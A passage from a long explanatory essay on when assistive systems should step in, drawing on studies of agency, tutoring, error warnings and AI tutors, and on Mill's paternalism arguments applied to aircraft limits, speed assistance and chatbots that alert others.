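Psychologists also use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*, in which the time between a person's act and its effect feels shorter than it is. When people deliberately press a key and a tone follows 400 milliseconds later, they tend to experience the gap as shorter, perhaps 350 milliseconds. In some experiments, participants estimate the gap directly. In others, they watch a fast clock hand and report where it was at each event. Many researchers treat the shortening as a sign of a feeling of control that comes before any conscious judgement.

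Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that people's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it. In their second experiment, 50 people played a simple online game in which moving a character left or right won or lost points. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and the character moved that way. In one version, the player chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

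People experienced the gap between the key press and the voice as about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, which indicates binding, but they did not experience the gap between the voice and the movement as shorter. Choosing the direction did not affect either gap, but it strongly affected the ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

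However, the two measures captured slightly different things. For the rating, players judged whether they had caused the movement, but the second gap ran from the computer's voice to the movement, neither of which was the player's own act. An estimate of the whole time from key press to movement would have matched the rating more closely.

The choice of zero is also a problem. Didion and colleagues first adjusted the estimates for the true length of each gap with a standard statistical method that normally leaves an average error of about zero over all the data. If the error is then negative for one gap, it is almost certain to be positive for the other. The difference between the gaps is sound evidence, but the claim that one gap showed binding and the other showed none is weaker. The researchers made the same adjustment in the first experiment and report that the raw errors gave a similar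 pattern.

Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reviews experiments in which binding also occurred when a machine caused the effect, and others in which it was no stronger for deliberate movements than for passive ones. One explanation is that people perceive two events as closer together in time whenever they believe one caused the other. Binding would then reflect a belief about cause and effect, whether or not the person feels in control. It would still be useful evidence, but it couldn't settle which of two assistants leaves people feeling more in charge. The measure also suits a key press better than driving, because the driver steers continuously and there is no single act to time.

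Toida distinguishes between the sense of control over a decision, a bodily action and an outcome. A driver who picks the route while the car corrects the steering keeps control of the decision but loses some control of the action. If the correction keeps the car on the road, the driver may feel more in control of the outcome. This could explain the maze result. It also means that people can answer a single question about "control" differently depending on which of the three they have in mind.

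Toida's main example is a magician who steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that the choice was free. A strong sense of control therefore doesn't show that nobody interfered. A designer who relied only on users' ratings of their sense of control could raise those ratings by making the corrections harder to notice.

### Help at the press of a button or after a pause

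The racing study changed the timing and the kind of correction together. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) kept the help the same and changed only what triggered it. The 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red car out. One group of 22 could press a button to have the AI make as many moves as they chose. Another group set a timer before each puzzle, so that the AI would make, for example, five moves whenever they had been inactive for ten seconds. A third group had no help.

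Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent a second, plus five cents for every move the AI made. Their bonus depended on how much they had left. The AI always played the shortest solution from the current position, and players who had help could stop it at any time.

Both kinds of help reduced wasted moves, but neither got people significantly further through the puzzles than no help did. The button group and the timer group used about the same amount of help. On average, the AI stepped in after a pause of 7.3 seconds in the timer group, while people in the button group paused for 4.7 seconds before pressing the button.

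On a seven-point scale, people with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0, compared with 4.1 for people with the button, and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8, compared with 3.8. Both differences were significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used, or for how far they had got. This is weak support for the timer, because only four of the 15 such adjusted comparisons were significant, and because the version people had may have affected both how much help they used and how far they got.

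Luo and colleagues also write that people with the timer did not report a loss of agency, but the questionnaire had no direct question about the sense of control. The closest item was about whether people could request the right amount of help, which suits a button better than a timer. In written comments, people in both groups said they liked being able to set how much the AI did.

With a timer of this kind, the user decides in advance when the system should step in, and the system only has to detect a pause, which is much easier than working out whether the person is stuck. But people also pause to think. Among the people who had no help, ten of the twelve who planned their moves in advance said they would want help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it after failed attempts. Some people in the button group wished the AI would step in when they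 were struggling, and one person with the timer would have preferred a button.

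## Before the mistake or after it

An assistant that waits for a pause, like the one in the Rush Hour study, often steps in after the user has made a mistake. Waiting gives the user more freedom from interference, and people can learn by correcting the mistake themselves. But undoing a mistake takes time, and some mistakes can't be undone.

Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *TRAFA*, compared warnings just before a mistake with warnings just after it. Participants sat at a table with seven Duplo blocks of different colours around a base plate. A screen listed the seven colour names for one second, and participants then had to stack the blocks in that order from memory.

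### Warning a second ahead

The name TRAFA comes from the three stages of the system, which the researchers call Track, Forecast and Act:

1. An overhead camera takes 15 pictures a second. The system finds the blocks and their colours, follows 42 points on the person's hands, and records which block the fingers touched last.
2. A small neural network uses the last second of hand movement and the positions of the blocks to predict where the hands will go in the next second.
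3. If the predicted path enters the area around the base plate, and the block touched last is not the next one in the order, the system gives a warning.

Suppose the next block should be yellow and the person picks up the blue one. The system does nothing while the person holds it. When the person moves it towards the plate, the screen flashes red and shows the right colour alongside the wrong one, or a tone sounds and a voice names a colour. Mokhtar and colleagues chose to forecast one second ahead because people need 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to react to what they see, and longer forecasts are less certain.

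Twenty people did the task twice in each of seven conditions, for a total of 280 trials. One condition had no warnings. In three, the warning came after a wrong placement, as a sound, a display or both. In the other three, the same kinds of warning came before the placement. Every trial had a new colour order, so nobody could improve by memorising an old one.

| | No warnings | Warnings after the error | Warnings before the error |
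|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Successful trials | 12.5% | 15% | 65% |
| Errors per trial | 2.70 | 2.06 | 0.74 |
| Warnings per trial | None | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Correct blocks per minute | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Total time | 33.1 s | 47.1 s | 46.9 s |

The success rates exaggerate the benefit of early warnings. A trial counted as a failure if the person made any wrong placement, even if they fixed it immediately. Late warnings came after the mistake, so the only people who could succeed with them were those who never needed a warning. This explains why late warnings did hardly better than none.

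The number of errors is a fairer comparison, because a late warning can still prevent the next error. Mokhtar and colleagues counted how many blocks someone would have to add, remove or swap to correct a participant's sequence of placements. All 20 participants made fewer errors with early warnings. This measure still slightly favours early warnings, because a late warning always follows an error that already counts.

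Early warnings did not save time overall. Wrong blocks were easy to remove, so preventing them could save little time, and the researchers noticed that people became more cautious and sometimes paused to reconsider when warned. People did place more correct blocks per minute with early warnings. They were fastest with no warnings, finishing about 14 seconds sooner but making the most errors.

A third of the trials with early warnings still failed, and most of these failures may have happened because the system didn't predict every wrong placement. In a separate test on 19 recorded trials, it correctly anticipated 86.9% of placements. If it catches wrong placements at the same rate, the chance of it catching all three of a person's wrong placements is 0.869³, or about 66%.

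After the experiment, 12 participants said they preferred early warnings, seven preferred late ones and one preferred none. Mokhtar and colleagues conclude that people did not find the early warnings intrusive. The vote is weak evidence for this, because a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur by chance about a third of the time if people had no preference between early and late warnings. One participant called the early sound warnings "sometimes too aggressive".

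### Why people could pick up the wrong block

The system could have warned people even earlier, as soon as they touched or reached for a wrong block. Mokhtar and colleagues deliberately did not count this as an error because they wanted people to be able to handle the blocks, rearrange them and change their minds. They cite research by Kirsh and Maglio showing that people often move objects to make a problem easier to think about, rather than to get closer to finishing it. A system that treats each of these movements as the start of a mistake interrupts the user's thinking.

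An earlier trigger will probably cause more false alarms, and the researchers' test of the forecasts gives some idea of how many. They compared the full system with a simple rule that assumes a person will place a block as soon as they touch it. The rule's predictions were right 96% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the full system, so the rule was wrong about four times as often but still rarely wrong.

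The false alarm rate could be much higher than 4%, though, because an alarm would sound only for wrong blocks, and people are probably more likely to put those back. Suppose people touch 100 blocks, 30 of them wrong, and put four back. If all four are wrong, then four of the 30 alarms, or 13%, are false. The rate would probably be even higher in a task that involves more handling, such as sorting the parts of a flat-pack wardrobe before deciding where to start.

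The choice of trigger also affects how much the user has to work out. TRAFA's warning includes the right colour, so a person who remembers only four of the seven can still build the tower. That is fine if the aim is a correct tower, but someone trying to learn the order would get less practice at recalling it. An earlier warning would leave them even less time to notice the mistake themselves.

### What a mistake can teach

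Metcalfe (2024) reports that people usually remember a correct answer better if they first gave a wrong one and were then corrected. Psychologists used to worry that making an error would make it stick in memory, but studies have largely found the opposite. An observer that prevents the wrong answer can therefore also prevent some of the learning.

Research on human tutoring supports a similar conclusion. VanLehn and colleagues found that students learned mostly at impasses, when they got stuck, made an error or were unsure. But a student who stays stuck may learn nothing and give up. Koedinger and Aleven call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*. Giving help can replace the effort that produces learning, but withholding it can waste the learner's time.

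The undesirable state that the observer should try to prevent depends on whether the person is doing a job or learning. For a factory worker, it may be a wrongly assembled part. For a student, a wrong line in an exercise does little harm, and the state to prevent is leaving the course unable to do the work. Preventing the wrong line could make that outcome more likely.

### Four versions of a programming tutor

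Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this with the Lisp Tutor, a program that watched students write code in the programming language Lisp. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, compared four versions:

- With *immediate correction*, the tutor interrupted at each error, explained it, deleted it and made the student try again.
- With *flagging*, it put the error in bold type, and the student could fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on.
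- With *checks on request*, it said nothing about errors until the student asked it to look at the code.
- With *no tutor*, students could only run their code to see whether it worked.

In the study, 55 students each used one of the versions for two lessons with 20 exercises in total. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes a later comparison over five lessons, which included harder material. The table shows results from both.

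| | Immediate correction | Flagging | Checks on request | No tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lessons: test score | 55% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Two lessons: minutes per exercise | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two lessons: how difficult students found the exercises (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Five lessons: test score | 55% | 55% | 58% | 43% |

The differences in test scores and times in the two-lesson study were not significant, so the low first score for immediate correction is not strong evidence for waiting. With about 14 students in each group, though, even a fairly large effect could have failed to reach significance. The groups also differed in ability because some students dropped out or were absent. Students with immediate correction had to type their code in a fixed order, while the others could write and edit it in any order, so the versions differed in more than the timing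 of feedback.

In the five-lesson study, the three groups with a tutor did about equally well, and all did better than the group without one. Students without a tutor took about three times as long as those with immediate correction, and still failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think test scores depend mainly on which exercises students solve and understand. If so, an observer can let a student make a mistake without harming their learning, as long as the student eventually reaches a working solution, though earlier correction gets them there faster.

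Corbett and Anderson reported the same pattern for the ACT Programming Tutor. Students who were corrected immediately finished the exercises fastest, but the three groups with a tutor did equally well on tests, and students showed little preference for any version.

Students made little use of the freedom to ask. In the two-lesson study, only three of the 11 students who could request a check did. In the five-lesson study, students with this option finished a first solution before asking for feedback in 90% of exercises. Students who saw their errors flagged usually fixed them straight away, although they were free to carry on. A designer who offers help only on request may therefore be giving many users little or no help.

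Students with less help also found the exercises easier. Corbett and Anderson suggest that people judge difficulty partly by how often someone points out their mistakes. In the groups with immediate correction or flagging, students who found the exercises harder tended to do worse on the test, so their impressions were fairly accurate. In the other two groups, difficulty ratings were not reliably related to test scores. People left to work alone can therefore misjudge how much they have learned.

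Ability also mattered more when students had less help. For each extra percentage point students scored on later tests in the course, they scored about 1.27 points higher on the first test without a tutor and 0.68 points higher with immediate correction. These estimates come from small groups, but they suggest that delaying help hurts weaker students more, because they are less likely to recover alone.

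Immediate correction also made students more careful, much as early warnings did in the block experiment, but they did not learn the rules better than students with flagging. The first time they had to apply a rule in the second lesson, students with immediate correction were right 83% of the time and took 18.9 seconds per correct step. Students with flagging were right 62% of the time and took 11.5 seconds.

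Good performance with help can therefore be poor evidence of learning. In another experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, students who received explanations of their errors fixed 65% of them at the first attempt, compared with 38% for students who learned only that they were wrong. Yet the two groups scored 90% and 91% on a quiz straight afterwards. Drivers with a filter in the racing study also showed a hint of over-reliance when the help stopped. Researchers have to test people without early intervention to find out whether it teaches them anything.

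### Teaching people to find their own errors

Critics of immediate feedback say that it stops students from practising how to notice and fix their own mistakes, so they propose delaying the feedback. In a 2005 article, Mathan and Koedinger argue for changing the tutor's model of good performance, which determines what it counts as an error, rather than the timing of its feedback.

A conventional tutor compares each step to what an expert would do and flags any difference. Mathan and Koedinger instead base their tutor on a model of an *intelligent novice*, a beginner who makes some reasonable mistakes but notices and fixes them. The tutor lets students make these mistakes, then guides them through finding and correcting the error.

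Suppose a student writes a spreadsheet formula that gives the right total in one row but wrong totals when copied to the rows below. A tutor based on an expert would flag the error as soon as the student entered the formula. A tutor based on an intelligent novice would let the student copy it, and step in if the student did not notice the wrong totals. It could then ask the student to compare two rows rather than give the right formula.

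The tutor can still give feedback promptly, but it does so when the student fails to notice an error rather than when they make one. The student practises checking the result, and the tutor does not have to let them struggle for an arbitrary length of time. Mokhtar and colleagues made a similar choice when they let people pick up a wrong block. In both cases, the designers gave the user more freedom from interference by counting fewer actions as errors.

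Human tutors seem to work in a similar way. *Tutoring* (1994), a study of recorded Lisp lessons, found that tutors were very active, confirming good steps, offering guidance and pointing out mistakes after students made them. They left students more of the work of fixing their mistakes than the computer tutors of the time did, but stepped in quickly enough to stop them floundering.

### A tutor that usually stays silent

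Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, tested a modern version of this approach. In their study, 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper while a phone camera recorded their work. The tutor was the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and people could ask it questions by typing or speaking. It worked in one of three ways:

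- For 40 people, it answered questions but could not see the paper.
- For 37 people, it could see the paper when answering questions.
- For 40 people, it also checked the paper between questions and could speak first.

At each check, the third version could point out a clear and important error, help someone who had been stuck on the same step for some time, or wait. Waiting was the default, and a pause alone did not count as being stuck. When the tutor pointed out an error, it explained why the error mattered and gave one hint, but did not supply the corrected expression. In one case, it told a learner that a term in a derivative was missing a factor and reminded them how to find it.

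The tutor made 5,047 checks and chose to wait after 96% of them. It sent 167 unrequested messages to 32 of the 40 learners, an average of about four per person in 35 minutes across all 40. Of these, 157 were about errors and 10 were for learners who were stuck. The tutor held back another 20 messages because the learner had written to it in the meantime.

Many checks probably showed correct work, a blank page or the same line as before, so the tutor had nothing to point out. The 96% figure therefore does not mean that it let most mistakes pass. To measure its restraint, researchers would need to count the errors it detected but did not point out.

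Everyone took a nine-question test before and after the session, without help from the AI.

| | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, cannot see the paper | 2.98 | 4.40 | 1.43 |
| Answers questions, can see the paper | 3.70 | 4.49 | 0.78 |
| Can also speak first | 3.38 | 4.90 | 1.52 |

All three groups improved, and the differences between them were not significant after the researchers adjusted for the first test. The study would probably have detected a difference of about 1.3 points, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It therefore gives no good evidence that unrequested messages helped or harmed learning.

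People who began with little knowledge may have benefited more from unrequested messages. In the researchers' model, people who scored one on the first test were about 1.1 points ahead if they received these messages than if their tutor could see the paper but only answered questions. For those who scored six, the gap was 0.2 points. This would fit the finding that weaker programming students lose more when help is scarce. But the difference between the gaps was not significant, and Kotalwar and colleagues looked for it only after seeing the test scores. They treat it as an idea for a larger study.

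Most people who received unrequested messages liked them. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.5 to the statement that the messages supported their progress, and 2.5 to the statement that the messages interrupted their work. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much control they felt over which step to try next. This may be because there were few messages, or because nearly all of them responded to a visible error.

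Twelve of the 40 people wanted the tutor to step in more often, and 11 of these had already received unrequested messages. One person had not realised that their first attempt was wrong, so would not have known to ask. Others wanted the tutor to point out errors but leave them to work out the next step. People can't express this preference with a single setting from "less help" to "more help". Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that designers choose separately when a tutor speaks, what it speaks about and how much of the work it does.

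### When an earlier warning is worth it

The threshold from Horvitz's work can show how these considerations fit together. A warning before the mistake is worthwhile when the chance that the user is about to make it is greater than

c / (c + R − L)

Here c is the burden of a false alarm, R is the burden of recovering from the mistake, and L is what the user would learn by making the mistake and recovering. The formula assumes that the early warning prevents the mistake but teaches nothing, and that without it the user would discover the mistake and fix it.

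Suppose a false alarm wastes 2 seconds and undoing the mistake takes 6. If the user would learn nothing from the mistake, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. If recovering from the mistake would save the user 4 seconds in later tasks, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 6 − 4), or 50%. If it would save 6 seconds or more, even a perfect forecast does not justify an early warning.

When a mistake is permanent, as with the collapsed bridge, the user can't practise recovering from it, so the benefits that tutoring researchers found in errors don't apply.

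A mistake can become harder to undo as the task goes on. Someone who puts the wrong block in second place has to remove one block if they find out immediately, but six if they find out after stacking all seven. The late warnings in the block experiment came right after each error, so they avoided most of this extra work. An observer may therefore be able to let a person make a mistake, but still need to speak before the person builds much on it.

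The value of learning depends on whether the user will face the task again without the observer. In the block experiment, the colour order changed every time, so remembering an old order didn't help. A calculus student has to solve the next problem alone, so finding a missing factor is useful practice. The same person can want different timing on different days. They may want the observer to wait while they learn to use a machine, but to warn them early when they are rushing to finish an order.

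The learner also has to notice the mistake. In the two-lesson programming study, most students who could ask for a check never did, and students with the least help had the least accurate idea of their progress. If a learner is unlikely to notice an error, the observer can point it out after it occurs and let the learner fix it. The learner then still gets much of the practice, without a long search for the error.

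Early warnings also need better forecasts than late ones. TRAFA already had the correct order and only had to predict whether a hand would carry a block to the plate. Everyday tasks are harder to interpret. *Pro²Assist* found that existing vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, struggled to tell from a single moment which step of a task a person was on. Someone tilting a cup to pour looks much like someone lifting it after pouring, although one has just begun the step and the other has nearly finished. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pause in writing may mean that the writer is concentrating, stuck for ideas or rereading.

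After a mistake, the observer often has much clearer evidence, such as a blue block on the plate or a missing factor on the page. When the forecast is poor, waiting for that evidence is usually better if the mistake is easy to undo. If the mistake is permanent, the observer has to warn people early, even though many of them will not need the warning.

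## Who decides how far the system may go

The philosopher John Stuart Mill used an unsafe bridge to explain when one person may stop another. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), someone is about to cross a bridge that is certainly unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, Mill argues, a passer-by may seize the person and turn them back. The argument has four steps:

1. Liberty is doing what one wants.
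2. The person wants to get across and "does not desire to fall into the river".
3. Anyone who walks on will fall.
4. Stopping the person therefore takes away nothing they want.

Mill limits this permission when a fall is possible but not certain. Only the person can then judge whether they have a good enough reason to risk it, so others should warn them but not hold them back, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

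The third step requires near certainty, which an observer rarely has. If the bridge holds 19 times out of 20, a passer-by who stops everyone mostly stops people who would have crossed safely. Only 9% of the alarms from the detector described earlier were real, so an alarm would be very weak grounds for seizing anyone.

The argument also depends on there being no time for a warning. Unlike a passer-by who has just arrived, a navigation app that has followed the driver for six minutes could have given one earlier. If the app stays silent for almost all of that time and then brakes the car, its delay has created the emergency that justifies the braking. Someone who values freedom from interference may like the long silence, but it leads to the most forceful intervention.

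### Soft and hard paternalism

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone for their own good without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, distinguishes two views of when it is justified. A *soft paternalist* would interfere only to make sure the person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. Suppose the walker speaks only Japanese, which the passer-by does not speak. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back until it was clear whether they knew about the bridge, and then let them go, even if they meant to die. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding the walker back even if they know about the bridge and are acting voluntarily.

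| Situation | Soft paternalist | Hard paternalist |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't know, and there is time for a warning | Warn | Warn |
| The person doesn't know, and there is no time | Stop, explain, release | Stop, explain, and sometimes keep holding |
| The person knows, and only they are at risk | Warn and let go | Sometimes stop |
| The person knows, and others are at risk | May stop, to protect the others | May stop, to protect the others |

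The last row is not about paternalism, because the reason for stopping the person is someone else's safety.

The case for hard paternalism is stronger than its reputation. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same title) finds two arguments in Mill, one from good consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from consequences can support only a presumption against interfering, which gives way wherever an outsider really does know better. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues that this happens often, and that in many cases people would reach their own goals more effectively if the government stopped them from acting on their decisions.

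Joel Feinberg, the best-known defender of the soft view, first held that no concern for a person's welfare could outweigh their autonomy, according to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002). By the end of his four-volume work, he accepted that such concerns always carry some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy.

Pope sets seven conditions for hard paternalism. The harm must be significant. The person must have little at stake in the activity, or an irrational attachment to it. There must be no less restrictive alternative. The interference must be likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict the person as little as possible. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions are met.

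The case of the driver who wants to squeeze past the barrier to save twenty minutes seems to meet several of these conditions, because the possible harm is severe and the benefit is small. But the app has no strong evidence about the driver's reasons, and while there is still time, a warning is less restrictive than braking. Even this defence of hard paternalism would therefore allow the app to do very little.

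### When the observer can't tell ignorance from choice

A warning can help separate people who don't know about a danger from those who do. Suppose 100 drivers are approaching a collapsed bridge, of whom 90 don't know about the collapse and ten know but plan to look for a way across. The app warns everyone while there is still room to stop. If 95% of the unaware drivers stop and 90% of the others continue, the drivers who go on include about 4.5 who hadn't known and nine who had.

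Before the warning, 90% of the drivers were unaware, but among those who continued after it, only a third were. So an early warning gives the observer evidence it could not get by watching, as long as it leaves time to see how the driver responds.

A third is still a large share of drivers to let go off a bridge. Some may have been talking, or mistaken the sound for a different alert. Mill's exception for people too absorbed to think would cover many of them. A soft paternalist could accept a car that stops, shows the reason and then lets the driver continue. The stop would save drivers who hadn't noticed the danger and delay the rest by perhaps ten seconds.

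Partly informed people, such as the driver who goes around a flood barrier, are harder to classify. On Feinberg's version of the soft view, others may supply the missing information and point out faulty reasoning, but must then respect a voluntary choice. The driver can already see that there is a flood, so under this view the observer should show the water's depth and speed if it has those measurements.

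Nobody has all the facts, though, so an eager observer could call almost any risky choice uninformed. Pope similarly accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover cases that are really hard paternalism. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe draws a useful distinction between people who are mistaken by standards within their own outlook and people who are mistaken only by someone else's. A driver who wants to get home alive and misjudges the current is mistaken by their own standards, while one who understands the danger and thinks a photograph of the flood is worth it may be mistaken only by other people's.

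Many real cases also put other people at risk. The driver may have a child in the back seat, and rescuers may have to enter the water. Mill defends risky choices only when the harm would fall on the person choosing, so his defense doesn't fully apply to a driver with passengers.

### From the reasons to the responses

These principles suggest a different response to each of the three reasons for heading into danger. A driver who lacks a fact needs to be told it. Mill similarly argues that the law may require labels on poison, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the contents are poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would be harder to justify, because it would stop some people with a legitimate use for the poison from buying it.

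A slip calls for a correction. If the driver means to take the turn-off and drifts past it, a gentle pull on the wheel helps them do what they intended. But the system has to be right about what the driver intended. *Konec nadležnih opozoril?* (2026), a Slovenian report on car safety, describes complaints by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, that lane-keeping systems often correct drivers who are not making a mistake. A correction should therefore be light enough that a driver who meant to cross the line can keep turning.

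If a person's choice is deliberate and doesn't endanger others, the system should give a warning that the person may ignore. If the choice does endanger others, there is still a reason to let the person override the system, because the system may be wrong. A driver has no right to endanger a pedestrian, for example, but may still need to accelerate if the car has misread a sign. The case for an override therefore rests on the possibility of system error as well as on a person's right to take risks.

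### Aircraft with limits a pilot can't exceed

Airliners are a good example because the pilot's decisions affect everyone on board. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Aviation Today (1999) compared the two main designs. Airbus uses *hard limits*, which keep the aircraft from exceeding 2.5 times normal gravity (2.5 g) however far the pilot pulls back, and also prevent it from stalling or banking too steeply. Boeing's 777 has *soft limits*, which the pilot can override, although the controls become heavier and warnings appear. According to Airways, Boeing later used the same approach in the 787 and the 747-8.

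Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who led a committee of the US pilots' union, wanted pilots to be able to override the 2.5 g limit. Regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 50% more than that, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might well prefer a damaged aircraft to a crash. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control and fell about 31,000 feet in two minutes. They pulled about 5 g while recovering, which tore off parts of the tail, but landed safely in San Francisco.

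John Lauber, who headed an Airbus safety office, answered that an Airbus would have given up height to keep its speed, and so would never have entered the dive. Lauber also opposed Rogers's idea of a button that would allow another half g with each press, because the extra half g could turn a near-stall into a stall and no data existed for training pilots to use the button.

Flight tests did not settle whether hard or soft limits are better. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), test pilots flew emergency pull-ups in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777, as if to avoid the ground. The Boeing's soft limits gave no distinct advantage. Pilots reached the target pull-up faster and more consistently in the Airbus, where they could pull the stick all the way back without fear of overstressing the aircraft. The test team still preferred soft limits, in case of situations the designers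 had not foreseen, but the report calls this a subjective judgement.

The report's best support for that judgement is an accident in Warsaw in 1993. An Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and began to skid. Its computers did not register a landing until there was weight on both main wheels, so they locked out reverse thrust and the other means of slowing down. By the time the wheels carried enough weight, there was too little runway left. The rule was meant to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, and its designers had not foreseen this kind of landing. Airbus later changed the logic but still gave pilots no manual override for it.

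Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of airliners with this kind of protection. Those aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and they include Boeing's 777 and 787. The figure is therefore evidence that modern aircraft as a whole are safer, but it does not show that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

The manufacturer proposes the limits and regulators decide whether to accept them. The European regulator's file on the A350, in EASA's *Normal Load Factor limiting System*, includes a letter in which Airbus agrees to a condition but asks for the limit to be treated differently at very high speeds. In its *Special Conditions* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted that the A350 would prevent a pilot from exceeding the load limit even on purpose.

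For a newer model, the A321neo XLR, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) require that the protections do not unduly limit the aircraft's manoeuvring, interfere with emergency procedures or hinder recovery once the aircraft is outside its normal limits. They neither require nor forbid an override. The pilots' union sent the only comment, in support. It may still have wanted an override, but both sides could accept a rule about what the pilot must remain able to do.

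### Cars that react to speeding

Intelligent speed assistance steps in when the driver exceeds the legal speed limit that the car detects from signs and maps. Road authorities set the limit, and the manufacturer chooses how the car responds. The European Union allows several types of response because some don't suit every vehicle.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires an off switch as well as an override. Switching the system off lasts for the current journey, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. The system is therefore on by default, and a driver who never wants it has to switch it off on every journey.

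Aladro (2026), in *La Unión Europea diseña un sistema para que los coches limiten la aceleración*, reports that drivers usually turn off the warning beep, and that the cameras misread worn signs and signs meant for neighbouring lanes. *Konec nadležnih opozoril?* cites a survey by the British firm Thatcham Research in which 82% of drivers said that driver-assistance systems in general made them feel safer, while nearly a quarter found them distracting or annoying. The same driver can feel both ways, for example by welcoming automatic emergency braking but hating the beep.

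ETSC, a safety campaign group, draws the opposite lesson from the same system. It considers the versions that cut engine power at the speed limit the most effective and the best liked. A car that merely stops gaining speed may also irritate the driver less than one that beeps, even though it intervenes more strongly.

The rules may become stricter. Aladro describes a system for 2030 that would ignore the accelerator above the speed limit except in an emergency, but overstates its status by presenting it as decided. The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) says only that the Commission is examining the technology. 24 часа's *ЕС въвежда система, която автоматично спира колите при превишена скорост от 2030*, a Bulgarian article that draws on The Telegraph, reports a Commission spokesperson as saying there is no final proposal.

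Drivers can't easily use Mill's rule about warning people who choose a risk to object to such a plan, because speeding endangers others. A better objection is that the car could misread a sign. If it applied a 30 km/h limit on a motorway, it would endanger its own driver and everyone behind. If drivers may override the system only in emergencies, someone also has to define an emergency, and the car has to detect one in time.

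### Chatbots that can alert someone else

A chatbot's strongest intervention is to bring in another person, such as a parent, a chosen contact or the police, because it can't physically restrain anyone or brake a car. The company that runs the chatbot largely sets its own threshold for doing so.

In August 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It was not reporting self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it introduced parental controls that let reviewers alert a parent if a teenager with a linked account showed signs of acute distress. A company can change rules like these without asking its users.

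The 2025 rules roughly match Mill's distinctions. Mill holds that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before it happens, and he excludes children from the freedom to take their own risks. Adults who might harm themselves are the difficult group. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be in the state of mind that Mill's exception describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that people would agree in advance to a short intervention to prevent suicide, because they know they can become depressed.

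A chatbot could put that agreement into practice by letting users name a friend for it to contact in a crisis. Alerting that friend would not be paternalism under the encyclopedia's definition, because the user would have consented.

A user can't take back an alert once a parent or police officer has read it, whereas a driver can release the brakes after a false alarm. The alert may save a life, but it may also reveal a teenager's secret to an abusive parent. If people expect their words to reach the police, some will stop telling the chatbot about the thoughts that worry them most, and it will have less chance to help. Telling the user before sending an alert would let them correct a misunderstanding. That seems right for many cases of self-harm, but it could be dangerous when the user is threatening someone else.

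Mill also warned that governments can easily abuse the power to prevent crime, because nearly every legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. A crime novelist and a poisoner may ask a chatbot the same questions. A reviewer who reads only those questions has little evidence of the person's intent, just as a navigation app has little evidence of whether a driver passed a turn-off on purpose.

### What a usable override needs

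A system may have an override that is useless in practice. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need to see what the system is doing, have clear options, and be able to start, finish and undo a change quickly.

The first requirement is notice. The 2009 landing on the Hudson River shows what can happen without it. US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, lost thrust after hitting geese. Just before touchdown, the captain pulled back to raise the nose, but the aircraft's protection system inhibited the manoeuvre, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the accident report as saying that the system weakened the captain's inputs in the last 50 feet, although the wing was still about 3.5 degrees short of its maximum angle. The same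 system let the captain pull all the way back without risking a stall, so it may also have helped.

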